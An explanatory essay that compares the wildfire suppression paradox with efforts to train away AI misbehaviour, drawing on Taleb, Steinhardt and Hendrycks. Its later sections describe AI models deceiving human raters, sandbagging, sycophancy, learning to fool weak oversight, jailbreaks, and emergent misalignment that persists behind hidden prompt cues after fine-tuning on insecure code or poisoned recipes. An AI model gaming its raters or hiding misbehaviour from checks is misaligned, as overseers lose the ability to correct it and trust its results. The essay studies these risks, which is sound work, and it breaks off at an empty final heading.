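# The wildfire suppression paradox and the suppression of small AI failures

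## How putting out small fires can make later fires worse

Fire suppression means putting out wildfires, whether they are still small or have already spread. It has been the usual response to wildfire in much of the world since the early twentieth century, and it does reduce the area that burns. In some forests, however, effective suppression can make later fires more severe and harder to put out, which ecologists call the wildfire paradox or the fire suppression paradox. Nassim Taleb, the essayist and former trader, has used it to illustrate a general rule about small shocks, but the finding itself concerns only particular kinds of forest, and ecologists still argue about which.

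Fuel load is the mass of burnable plant material in a given area, mostly dead wood and undergrowth. Fire severity is the damage a fire does to vegetation and soil. A fire can be large without being severe. Many dry pine forests used to have fires that covered a lot of ground but killed few mature trees.

Researchers define the paradox in two ways. In *How Does Fire Suppression Alter the Wildfire Regime?*, Hai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define it as a pattern in which more effective suppression is followed by more severe fires. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) include the cause in their definition. Putting out a fire today lets fuel build up, which makes future fires harder to suppress. The second definition is more useful because fires in a heavily suppressed landscape can also look worse for a reason unrelated to fuel.

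### Fuel accumulation

Where mild fires pass through a forest every few years, they burn off dead wood and seedlings and leave the large trees standing. When crews put those fires out, this material builds up year after year. Mild fires also leave patches with too little fuel to burn again soon, which act as natural firebreaks across the landscape. Hai and colleagues explain that suppression removes these firebreaks, so a fire that escapes can spread farther.

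The forest-fire model, a simple computer model that Drossel and Schwabl introduced in 1992, illustrates how putting out small fires can make later fires worse. The model is a square grid of cells. At each step, the program picks a cell at random and plants a tree there if the cell is empty. Every so often, it drops a match on a random cell instead. If the match lands on a tree, that tree burns at once, along with every tree connected to it by an unbroken chain of neighbouring trees. Then planting resumes. The only settings are the size of the grid and the number of planting attempts between matches.

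Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998), in *Forest fires*, found that real fires and the model's fires both follow a power law. Each doubling in size divides the number of fires by roughly the same factor, over many orders of magnitude. In *Log-periodic behavior in a forest-fire model* (2005), the same researchers showed the effect of rarer matches on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384. With a match every 125 steps, trees burn before large clusters can form, and fires of more than about 800 trees are scarcer than the power law predicts. With a match every 2,000 steps, clusters have time to join up across the grid. The largest fires are then more common than the power law predicts, and every fire of more than 5,300 trees spans the grid. With a match every 20,000 steps, the big fires bunch around a few sizes: roughly 11,400, 14,975, 15,970 and 16,260 trees.

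A short calculation explains those sizes. On an empty grid of *N* cells, *t* planting attempts fill on average a share 1 − e^(−*t*/*N*) of the cells. With *t* = 20,000 and *N* = 16,384, the share is about 70%, or roughly 11,550 trees, close to the first size on the list. If the next match falls on an empty cell, nothing burns, the forest grows for another 20,000 steps, and the share reaches 91%, or about 14,960 trees, close to the second size. Another miss gives the third. Each miss makes the next fire bigger, but by less each time, because fewer empty cells remain to be filled.

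If someone stamps out a match immediately, the grid stays as it was, so perfect suppression of most fires has the same effect in this model as rarer sparks. The trees remain, and a later fire burns them. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of this kind of statistics, cautions that no one seriously suggests the model accurately represents the real world. The model has no weather, and every fire kills everything it touches, so it can show fires growing larger but not a mild fire becoming a severe one.

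### Suppression bias

Suppression would change which fires people see even if fuel never built up in forests. Crews can usually put out a slow fire on a damp, still day, but they can do little about one that high wind is driving through the treetops. Suppression therefore removes mild fires and leaves extreme ones, a skew that Kreider and colleagues call the suppression bias.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose that 1,000 fires would burn if nobody intervened: 900 mild ones, with a severity of 20 on some scale, and 100 extreme ones, with a severity of 80. Crews stop 95% of the mild fires and 20% of the extreme ones.

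| | Mild fires (severity 20) | Extreme fires (severity 80) | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 900 | 100 | 26 |
| With suppression | 45 | 80 | 58.4 |

The average fire is now more than twice as severe. Yet there are fewer extreme fires than before, nobody has added any fuel, and each of the 125 remaining fires would have burned just as fiercely without the crews. Total severity across all the fires falls from 26,000 to 7,300. Someone who studied only the fires that escaped would wrongly conclude that the forest had become far more dangerous. Of the two mechanisms, only fuel accumulation makes the future more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

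Measuring the bias in real landscapes is difficult because people suppress fires almost everywhere, leaving little to compare against, so Kreider and colleagues used a simulation. Each simulated fire starts on a random day in a 150-day season, with its own sequence of wind and moisture, and spreads across uniform fuel according to standard equations of fire behaviour. The researchers ran each fire under five policies. In the most aggressive, crews arrive after one hour, and any fire that escapes them meets further suppression, whose effect shrinks to almost nothing as the fire becomes more intense. In two gentler versions, crews arrive after two and four hours. A fourth policy, called progressive suppression, lets mild fire spread and concentrates effort on the more intense fire that crews can still contain. The fifth has no suppression. One set of runs varied the dryness of the fuel and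 another varied its quantity, with five million simulated fires in each.

On a severity scale that runs from zero for unburned ground to three, aggressive suppression raised the average by 0.22 across the range of fuel loads. Without suppression, an equal rise would have taken 102 years of fuel accumulation. Across the range of dryness, aggressive suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity. None of this can come from fuel building up after suppression, because the researchers fixed the fuel load for each fire and no fire affected the next. The simulation therefore isolates the bias, but it excludes the wildfire paradox in the strict sense, so Kreider and colleagues suggest that their results may understate the full effect of suppression.

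Kreider reports in *Fighting Every Wildfire Ensures The Big Fires Are More Extreme* that firefighters stop about 98% of US wildfires before they reach 100 acres, and that the 2% that escape account for about 98% of the area burned in a typical year. The simulation produced a result similar to this observed pattern. Under aggressive suppression, the largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% under no suppression.

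The Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026), a brief that Kreider wrote for land managers, suggests that suppression may increase average severity more through the bias than through fuel. That suggestion is about the average fire. Neither it nor the 102-year comparison means that the bias does more damage overall, and suppression reduced the total area burned in both the simulation and the invented example. But as the simulated climate dried, burned area doubled every 14 years under aggressive suppression, compared with every 39 years without it. Part of that gap arises because suppression keeps the initial burned area very low, so the area added when conditions worsen and more fires escape is a much larger proportion of it.

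The bias can still do harm of its own. Extreme fires leave fewer seed trees and less shade, so forests recover from them more slowly. People who have only experienced extreme fires are also less likely to support letting mild ones burn. *Negative consequences of positive feedback* (Calkin, Thompson and Finney, 2015) describes a related feedback loop in the United States, in which public expectations and managers' incentives lead to more suppression, which increases later risk and then leads to stronger demands for suppression. The bias may therefore eventually lead to more fuel, but indirectly, through public opinion and agency policy.

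### Where the paradox holds

The suppression paradox best fits dry forests that used to burn often. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* is a study of fire scars in tree rings from the Jemez Mountains in New Mexico. The scars record 102 large fires between 1508 and 1899, typically three years apart and never more than 12. The next significant fire came 78 years after 1899. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 20 large-fire years in that time.

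That gap is part of a pattern across North America. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) compares the years before 1880 with 1984 to 2022 at 1,851 sites in the United States and Canada where scarred trees record past fires. At the historical rate, the sites would have burned 4,346 times in the later period, but they burned 989 times, or 23% of that number. In 2020, a notorious fire year in the western United States, 6% of the sites burned, the same share as in an ordinary year before 1880. In 1748, the most widespread fire year in the record, 29% burned.

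Many of these forests burn less often than they used to, but their fires are increasingly severe. Fuel accumulation would produce that combination, and so would suppression bias, though a warming climate also contributes. Parks and colleagues describe a change in the role of fire, which used to clear fuel and so keep the next fire mild, but now often kills so many trees that the forest fails to grow back. Their sample of the continent's forests over-represents those with a history of frequent, mild fire, because a tree has to survive a fire to record it. In one far northern region, the Taiga and Hudson Plain, the sites burned more often than expected (51 times rather than 32). In parts of the eastern United States, the absence of fire has let in shade-tolerant trees that keep the ground damp and make the forest less flammable, which is the reverse of what the paradox predicts.

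Researchers have long disputed whether suppression has made fires worse in chaparral, the dense shrubland of southern California. Richard Minnich argued in 1983, from a comparison with Baja California across the Mexican border, that suppression had reduced the number of fires and made the remaining ones larger, faster and more intense. Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais disagreed in *Reexamining fire suppression impacts on brushland fire regimes* (1999), reporting that large fires did not depend on old stands of fuel. Using a statewide database of fires since 1910, they found that neither fire frequency nor burned area had declined and that fires had not grown larger. Population growth had brought more ignitions, and suppression had roughly offset them. In *Historic fire regime in southern California shrublands* (2001), Keeley and Fotheringham judged the cross-border comparison inconclusive.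 They found no evidence that fire policy had created the region's huge fires, which the dry Santa Ana winds drive.

Price, Bradstock and colleagues (2012) still described the question as vigorously debated in *The impact of antecedent fire area*. But the statewide record is strong evidence against Minnich's view, because fuel can build up beyond its old level only where fire has become rarer, and fire had not become rarer over the twentieth century. Chaparral can also burn again soon after a fire, so a missed fire makes less difference there than under ponderosa pine.

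Suppression has probably had less effect on later fires in high-elevation forests. In Yellowstone's subalpine forests, the natural interval between fires is 100 to 500 years, and suppression was not consistently effective until about 1945. The four decades between then and the 1988 fires were a small part of such an interval. Drought and wind drove the 1988 fires through young and old stands alike, burning more than 250,000 hectares of the greater Yellowstone region, and earlier suppression probably made little difference. In *The interaction of fire, fuels, and climate across Rocky Mountain forests*, Schoennagel, Veblen and Romme (2004) complained that policymakers were uncritically applying a model from dry ponderosa pine forests throughout the Rocky Mountains, and warned that one approach to fuel reduction would not suit every forest.

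Given this variety, it is unsurprising that studies disagree about the paradox. Hai and colleagues screened 974 publications and kept 37 studies, which covered 50 study areas. The results supported the paradox in 38% of the areas and opposed it in 40%, and in the rest the evidence was inconclusive. Supporting studies tended to cover smaller areas and longer periods, and almost half of them spanned more than a century. Opposing studies were often short, with 40% covering 25 years or less. Fuel takes decades to build up, so some of the short studies may have stopped too early to detect an effect. There is also a bias in the other direction, because Hai and colleagues counted a study as support if suppression had increased the size or intensity of fires, or the number or extent of very large ones. Suppression bias alone could raise average size and intensity, so some of the 38% may not be evidence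 of fuel buildup.

Suppression works in some places. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that, in simulations of Catalonia, strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%, with little variation between climate scenarios.

### Burning on purpose

Where mild fire is too rare, managers can reintroduce it. They light prescribed fires in weather they choose, and they let some lightning fires burn under watch, a practice called managed wildfire. Many Indigenous communities have their own burning traditions, which long predate suppression.

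Prescribed burning and letting more fires burn have worked for decades in some places. Frequent prescribed burning at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has returned its longleaf pine forest to its historical range of one fire every one to ten years. In the Gila Wilderness in New Mexico, the Saguaro Wilderness in Arizona and parts of Yosemite, a policy change in the 1970s allowed more fires to burn, and Parks and colleagues report that this lowered the risk of high-severity fire, among other results. They support a 10- to 100-fold increase in prescribed fire and related treatments.

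Letting mild fires burn, or setting them deliberately, mainly makes fires less severe and may not reduce the total area burned. A 2007 simulation by Piñol, Castellnou and Beven, included in the review by Hai and colleagues, produced the same total burned area under suppression and under prescribed burning, but suppression made the fires more intense and prescribed burning made them less intense. In the simulation by Kreider and colleagues, progressive suppression cut the share of each fire that burned at high severity by 15 to 17% compared with no suppression. Progressive suppression would probably also mean more days of light smoke, which would harm health even if it prevented some days of very heavy smoke.

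Escape is the larger danger. In April 2022 the US Forest Service lost control of a prescribed burn in New Mexico's Santa Fe National Forest. It merged with a second fire, which had smouldered since January in piles of cut wood that the agency had set alight. The combined Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon fire covered more than 340,000 acres and was the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history. In July 2025 lightning started the Dragon Bravo fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon. Managers at first tried to confine it rather than put it out. About a week later strong winds pushed it past their lines, and it destroyed the Grand Canyon Lodge.

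Delaying progressive suppression makes it harder to use. Kreider and colleagues found that opportunities for it shrink as conditions become more favourable to fire, and more houses in flammable areas reduce them further. The forests that have gone longest without mild fire are therefore likely to be among the hardest places to reintroduce it safely.

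## Taleb's rule and Steinhardt's account of complex systems

Nassim Taleb treats the forest as one case of a general rule that preventing small shocks tends to bring on larger ones later. In *Learning to Love Volatility*, a 2012 newspaper essay whose text appears in Farnam Street's *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility*, he argues that an economy policymakers keep artificially calm is like a forest floor where flammable material piles up because nothing burns. Problems stay hidden, and the explosion comes later and does more damage. His main example is Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who tried to smooth out booms and recessions with cheap money. Taleb blames this for hidden debt and a property bubble.

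A year earlier, Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth had applied the idea to politics in *The Black Swan of Cairo*. According to the notes in Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility*, they argued that a system whose ups and downs are artificially suppressed tends to become extremely fragile while showing no visible risk. They thought the dictatorships in Tunisia and Egypt had caused the 2011 uprisings there. Rising commodity prices, which many commentators had blamed, were in their view only the trigger, like the last grain of sand added before a sand pile collapses.

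Taleb's book *Antifragile* (2012) takes the rule further. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells its story of two brothers. John works for a bank and earns $3,000 every month. George drives a cab and averages the same amount, but some months he earns much less. John seems safer until his bank fails and he earns nothing, whereas George's slow weeks prompt him to find new customers or cut his spending. Taleb also compares the frequent small wars of the past to controlled burns, and thinks the alliances and institutions that prevent them make a giant war more likely.

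The fire comparison fits some of these cases better than others. In the economy, the fuel is debt, and cheap money added to it. John's steady salary leaves him unprepared for his bank to fail, but it does not make the failure more likely. It is unclear what a prevented skirmish would leave behind to feed a larger war. Alliances might make wars bigger simply by drawing more countries into each quarrel. Astral Codex Ten raises a similar doubt about Taleb's other examples, asking whether financial options, evolution and exercise have anything in common or whether each gains from disorder for a different reason.

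### The curvature of harm

Taleb calls something fragile if it loses from variability and antifragile if it gains from it. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, give a simple test. Let *f*(*x*) be the harm that a shock of size *x* does. Now replace two equal shocks of size *x* with one that is larger by λ and one that is smaller by λ. The average harm changes by

*F* = [*f*(*x* + λ) + *f*(*x* − λ)] / 2 − *f*(*x*).

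The thing is fragile over that range if *F* is positive, because unevenness then adds harm, and antifragile if *F* is negative. For small λ, *F* is proportional to the second derivative of *f*, so its sign depends on which way the harm curve bends. A coffee cup is fragile because it can take any number of light knocks but breaks in one fall. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012) applies the same idea to extreme losses, defining fragility as how fast the expected losses beyond a chosen threshold grow as the surroundings become more variable.

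Suppose that harm equals the square of a shock's size. Then *F* is λ² everywhere, and the thing is always fragile. Ten shocks of size 1 do 10 units of harm in total, while one shock of size 10 does 100. Ten small shocks are therefore better than one large one, but it doesn't follow that preventing the small shocks is a mistake. If someone prevents all ten and nothing carries over to later shocks, the harm falls from 10 to zero.

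The argument against suppression must therefore also assume that suppressed shocks add up. Suppose harm is the square of a shock's size, and each suppressed shock of size 1 leaves behind a share *r*, which later arrives together with the rest. Ten suppressed shocks then produce a single shock of size 10*r*, which does 100*r*² units of harm. That exceeds the 10 units from the original shocks only if *r* is above about 32%. For a hundred suppressed shocks, the threshold drops to 10%. Long suppression can thus do harm even when little carries over each time, but if nothing carries over, it does no harm, however steeply harm rises with size. In a dry pine forest, dead wood carries over from one year to the next. Applying the rule to an AI system requires identifying what a suppressed failure leaves behind.

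Taleb and West say that antifragility holds only within a certain range of variation, and only if something caps the worst losses. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the cap with an option to buy oil, where the investor gains from wide price swings because the contract limits the loss. Oil costs $10, and the investor pays $1 for the right to buy it at $10 next year. If the price can move by $2, the investor can make or lose at most $1. If it can move by $100, the investor can make up to $99 and still can't lose more than $1.

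### When small failures help

A small failure makes a system safer only if it reduces accumulated danger or someone learns from it. It must also stay contained, and it must not be a kind of failure that could have been ruinous.

Taleb's best-known example of a useful failure is the plane crash, whose benefit comes entirely from learning. Investigators find the cause and the industry removes it, which makes the next crash less likely. A crash doesn't reduce a built-up hazard directly, as a small fire does when it burns dead wood. The industry also tries to prevent every crash, and the inquiry is part of that effort. The example therefore supports studying failures that occur, but it is a poor argument for permitting them. Restaurants, another of Taleb's examples, come closer to his rule, since bad ones close all the time and better ones take their place.

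Bank failures, by contrast, weaken the whole financial system. When a firm cannot repay its debts, its lenders become wary of lending to others, and firms that need to renew their loans get into trouble too. Taleb contrasts this with the technology companies that collapsed in 2000. They had raised money by selling shares instead of borrowing, so their failures did not spread. Whether a failure stays contained depends on its initial size and on how the parts of the system are connected.

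Taleb excludes ruinous risks from trial and error. In the 2012 essay, he says it is crucial that errors do little harm and can bring large gains. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguish local harm, which people can weigh against benefits and learn from, from irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. Someone who takes a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, which may look acceptable once, has a 63% chance of ruin after 10,000 times and a more than 99% chance after 50,000. People can't rely on experience to avoid ruin, because the evidence arrives too late to use. The paper therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky action and, as its main application, calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops.

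That rule gives little guidance when every option carries some risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as effectively infinite, so the expected harm is infinite whether the probability of ruin is small or large. If tolerating an AI failure and suppressing it could both end in catastrophe, someone still has to compare the probabilities.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, apply antifragility directly to AI and respect these conditions. They want developers to stress-test systems in simulations or at small scale, where failures are recoverable, and to keep the ordinary safeguards. They consider a system fragile if the gap grows over time between the best result anyone could achieve in the real world and the result of the policy that looks best to developers, whose picture of the world is imperfect.

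Jin and Lee write that unaddressed vulnerabilities accumulate into large failures, which sounds like fuel building up in a forest where small fires are suppressed. Their main example from language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, and they note that new ones often emerge within days of an update. Attackers can keep finding new jailbreaks whether or not anyone has suppressed the old ones, so the example supports constant testing but does not show that patching small flaws makes the next flaw bigger.

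It also matters whether people or the AI itself does the learning. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* lists antifragility among the principles of safe design, but warns that an AI that keeps learning after its release can learn the wrong things. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. It soon began posting racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Investigators do the learning after a plane crash, but Tay itself was learning, and some of the users it learned from were malicious.

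### Correcting, masking and concealing

"Suppressing a failure" can mean correcting it, masking it or concealing it. When a car's oil light comes on because of a leak, the owner can correct the failure by repairing the leak, mask it by removing the bulb, or conceal it from a buyer by selling the car without mentioning the light. Taleb's warning applies only to masking and concealing.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, uses safety engineers' distinction between losses, which are bad outcomes, and hazards, which are the conditions that can lead to them. Correcting a failure removes the hazard. Masking a failure removes a sign of the hazard, or a small loss, but leaves the hazard in place. Concealing a failure also leaves the hazard in place, and it keeps other people from protecting themselves.

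Fire suppression in a dry forest resembles masking, though it prevents a real loss each time. It also lets fuel build up, which makes the hazard grow. Masking can postpone a failure or make people careless without having this effect. For example, a broken oil light does not itself worsen an oil leak, and the driver is worse off only because nobody repairs the leak.

What counts as correcting a fault depends on how far back one traces its cause. Hendrycks argues that fixing AI products one at a time may achieve little if competition keeps pushing companies to skip safety work. Each repair would fix a real fault, but new ones would keep appearing.

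Good repairs and good disguises both produce a quiet record, so people can't tell from the record which has happened. Taleb and colleagues write that decades of stability before the 2008 crisis deceived people who relied on historical data. Taleb's usual analogy is a turkey that farmers feed well every day until they slaughter it. But Hendrycks also describes the opposite error, the preparedness paradox, in which precautions work so well that they look unnecessary. To tell repairs from disguises, people have to measure the hazard itself, such as the dead wood in a forest or the debt in a bank. It is much less obvious what to measure in a neural network.

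### Steinhardt on neural networks

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* on his blog, Bounded Regret, in 2023. He argues that neural networks, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, are complex adaptive systems, and that straightforward attempts to control such systems have unintended consequences. He does not use the wildfire example.

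A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that adjust to their surroundings and to one another. Steinhardt's examples include traffic, ecosystems, financial markets and the human brain. A city builds highways to relieve congestion, and the new roads attract enough drivers to make it worse. A park brings in a predator to control an invasive species, and the predator eats the native animals too. A central bank cuts interest rates to help the economy grow, and investors take bigger risks until a bubble bursts.

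Of these, only the interest-rate example, which is also Taleb's, has the structure of the wildfire paradox, with danger building up during a calm period. The highway just fails to do its job. Hendrycks, who was a doctoral student in Steinhardt's lab, gives a similar case from Mexico City, which in 1989 restricted the days on which each car could be on the road. Emissions fell at first and then rose above their old level, because people bought second cars that were often older and dirtier. The rule had not been storing up pollution, so the case shows that adaptation can defeat an attempt at control even when no danger has been building up.

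Steinhardt puts neural networks in this group for several reasons. Their internal structure forms during training, as their parts adjust to one another, instead of being designed by hand. Networks often learn several copies of the same function, which makes them harder to analyse. New behaviours can also appear when developers build larger versions. Researchers noticed some important ones, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (underperforming on a task), only after running large-scale automated tests.

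He then argues that three standard tools of engineering fall short:

- **Reliability.** A government could test a public message on many audiences and send it through many channels, but people might still react against it, and saturation could itself cause a backlash.
- **Modularity**, or dividing a system into separate parts, is hard to maintain because the parts adapt to each other. The US constitution separates the branches of government, and over time each has found ways to extend its power.
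- **Redundancy.** Spare components make a bridge safer. In a complex system, they also make it harder to intervene, much as closing one street sends its traffic down the next.

Readers of the post objected to this part of the argument, and one called it somewhat circular. If "complex" partly means "hard to understand", it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. This objection applies more to Hendrycks than to Steinhardt, because Hendrycks defines complex systems partly by features that nobody can, in practice, derive from studying the parts. He accepts that complexity may lie in people's understanding instead of in the system, and notes that superconductivity looked complex until physicists explained it. Steinhardt's definition does not mention difficulty, so his claim is not true by definition.

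The same reader also complained that the examples mostly show a single attempt at control. Governments and companies usually try again, and each attempt gives them information for the next. The post also doesn't address whether American government would have been worse without the separation of powers. These objections are stronger, because GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, supplied the examples of systems that are hard to control, and such a list naturally leaves out the interventions that worked. A study of only the fires that crews failed to stop would have the same weakness. Hendrycks includes some successes, such as the recovery of the ozone layer after a 1987 international agreement to phase out the chemicals that damaged it, but he stresses that they took enormous effort over many years.

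Steinhardt raises the objection that neural networks may not be like his other examples. Markets and ecosystems are made up of people and animals, which pursue goals, but a single artificial neuron does not. He replies that groups of neurons might come to act in goal-directed ways, much as a compulsion in a human brain can persist against the person's wishes. He also points out that a network in use belongs to a larger system of people and other software, where users look for ways around its safeguards, for example. The second reply is more convincing, because the people involved certainly adapt. The first was largely a prediction, since Steinhardt wrote in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet commonplace in neural networks, though he expected them to arise.

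Most of Steinhardt's lessons are about prevention. He says developers should consider not building some systems at all, and should avoid feedback loops that rapidly increase a system's abilities. They should use a variety of models so that one can check another, and train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. He also advises making a model safe throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a large amount of text. If a model comes out of pretraining with unsafe goals, he does not expect fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, to solve the problem.

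### Weak doses and strong oversight

Antibiotic resistance is the closest parallel to the wildfire paradox in Steinhardt's post. A low dose leaves some bacteria alive, and the survivors evolve resistance. He therefore wants a dose well above what is needed to kill all the bacteria.

Steinhardt applies the same reasoning to training. If developers start with human evaluators who make many mistakes and bring in better ones later, the model could learn to fool the first evaluators, then improve its deception a little each time the checks improve. If oversight is strong from the start, small deceptions fail. Only a large departure from the model's existing behaviour would succeed, so the model might never learn to deceive.

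Taleb and Steinhardt both think that mild stress strengthens whatever survives it. Their advice seems opposite, since Taleb would let small shocks through and Steinhardt would stop small deceptions as early and as firmly as possible, but they have different survivors in mind. Taleb's examples are things people want to strengthen, such as bone or the restaurant trade, while Steinhardt's is the bacterium, which people do not want to strengthen. Taleb's mathematics does not always support gentle treatment either. Taleb and West cite an experiment in which intermittent high doses of a cancer drug delayed resistance in one type of lung cancer.

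The choice between the two depends on whether developers or the model learns more from a small failure. If developers learn more, as crash investigators do, small visible failures are useful and hiding them is dangerous. If the model learns more about passing the checks than developers learn about the model, each half-effective correction makes the next failure harder to see. The model's growing skill at evading oversight would then be the fuel, and weak correction would add to it.

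Steinhardt's advice also assumes that strong oversight is possible. Another reader of the post denied this, arguing that no oversight counts as high-quality once a model is far more capable than its overseers. If so, developers can provide only weak oversight of such models. Disease control shows that suppression can be complete when the target cannot adapt in time. Hendrycks points out that the World Health Organization launched an intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967 and declared it eradicated in 1980, whereas influenza evolves quickly enough to escape the immunity vaccines provide.

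Even incomplete suppression may be worthwhile. Hendrycks cites an estimate that antibiotics saved around 200,000 lives a year in the United States in the early 2000s. In 2019, US health officials attributed more than 35,000 deaths a year to resistant bacteria. Despite the resistance they breed, he calls antibiotics a monumental advance.

Hendrycks writes about rare disasters, sand piles and interventions that backfire, but his discussions of those subjects do not make the forest-fire argument about AI. He comes closest in a passage on layers of defence, where he notes that someone who avoids infection by avoiding other people may end up with a weaker immune system. He uses the example to show that safety measures can interfere with one another, and he still recommends having several, as long as designers check how they interact.

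## Whether training away visible misbehaviour hides it

Developers usually respond to a model's bad behaviour with more training, penalising the behaviour or showing the model better examples until it no longer appears in their tests. The training may correct the fault or only hide it, and the test results look the same either way.

### Which deceptions a penalty removes

Steinhardt worked through an example in another 2023 blog post. By deception he means fooling the rater instead of doing the task because that scores at least as well, and he makes no claim about intent. In the example, human raters score a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that the raters miss gets 6.5, and a deceptive answer that they catch gets 1. If deception succeeds with probability *p*, its average score is 6.5*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds 6 only when *p* is above 10/11,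 or about 91%.

If training reliably found the highest-scoring behaviour, a model that could get away with deception 90% of the time would therefore never deceive, while one that could get away with it 92% of the time would always deceive. Steinhardt expects a more gradual change in practice, because the chance of success varies from question to question.

With a harsher penalty, a larger share of deceptions must go uncaught for deception to raise the average score. If a caught deception scored −10, that share would have to exceed 16/16.5, or about 97%. More generally, if a caught deception scores *c*, deception raises the average score as long as raters catch less than a share 0.5/(6.5 − *c*) of the attempts. This limit shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero.

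To illustrate how the penalty affects what raters see, suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, and its chance of getting away with deception ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across them.

| Chance of success | Score when caught | Deceptions | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 1 | 909 | 41 |
| 0 to 100% | −10 | 303 | 5 |
| 90 to 100% | −10 | 3,030 | 46 |

The harsher penalty reduces deceptions by two-thirds but reduces caught deceptions by almost nine-tenths, so the record improves more than the behaviour does. The last row shows a more capable model under the same harsh penalty. Raters catch about as many deceptions as in the first row, although the model produces more than three times as many. Penalties remove clumsy deception first, so the absence of clumsy deception is weak evidence that a model isn't deceiving more skilfully.

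Suppression bias makes a forest look more dangerous than it is, because people notice the huge fires that escape suppression. The deceptions that escape training go unnoticed, so they make a model look safer than it is. The example also has no equivalent of fuel building up, because the harsher penalty reduces deception even when the missed cases are counted, and the later increase comes entirely from greater capability.

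### Bad behaviour that spreads

Steinhardt's calculation is about what training would favour, not what any model has done. The closest experimental evidence is research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and stated falsehoods in conversations that had nothing to do with code. About 20% of its answers to test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

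In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, fine-tuning the model on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the prompts in the training data so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable in context.

The researchers mainly used GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1, and repeated some experiments on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. They collected 100 answers to each question and had GPT-4o judge them. Then they asked the questions again with a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to write the answer as text inside a Python program.

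| Training | Model | Misaligned on standard questions | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

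Mixing in harmless data mostly hid the misbehaviour rather than removing it. A model trained on a set that was 90% insecure code could still show almost no misbehaviour on the standard questions. Cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% barely changed GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour under the coding prompt, and some misbehaviour remained even when the share was 5%. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

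The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, every fish recipe in the training data contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

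Further training on harmless examples worked much better than mixing. With the coding prompt, the model still misbehaved in 0.41% of answers, which was ten times the rate without the prompt but probably far below the starting rate. Misbehaviour under that prompt increased with the share of insecure code, so a model trained only on insecure code would presumably have started at 25% or more. If so, the further training removed over 98% of the misbehaviour under the coding prompt. The 0.41% is only about ten answers, since the test used eight questions with 100 answers to each across three training runs.

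Ten answers alone would be weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and with a different set of harmless examples. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misbehaviour remained after training on about 43,000 harmless examples. The repair seems to have corrected most of the misbehaviour and masked a small remainder.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular features of a prompt, or cues. The remedies reduce the general shift but don't fully erase the tendencies tied to cues. The remedies also often reduce misbehaviour when the cue is present, so Dubiński and colleagues still think they may be worth using. In most of these experiments, the remedy left a smaller and less visible problem. Nothing here suggests that this problem grows with each round of harmless training, the way dead wood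 keeps piling up for as long as crews put out fires.

Even a small remainder can matter, because once a cue triggers it, the misbehaviour is as broad as in the original experiments. Testers who don't know what was wrong with the training data are unlikely to guess the cue, and they can't try every prompt. A few bad examples could easily enter a commercial model's large and varied training set by accident, and harmless data would then dilute them much as the researchers diluted theirs on purpose.

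### Inoculation prompting

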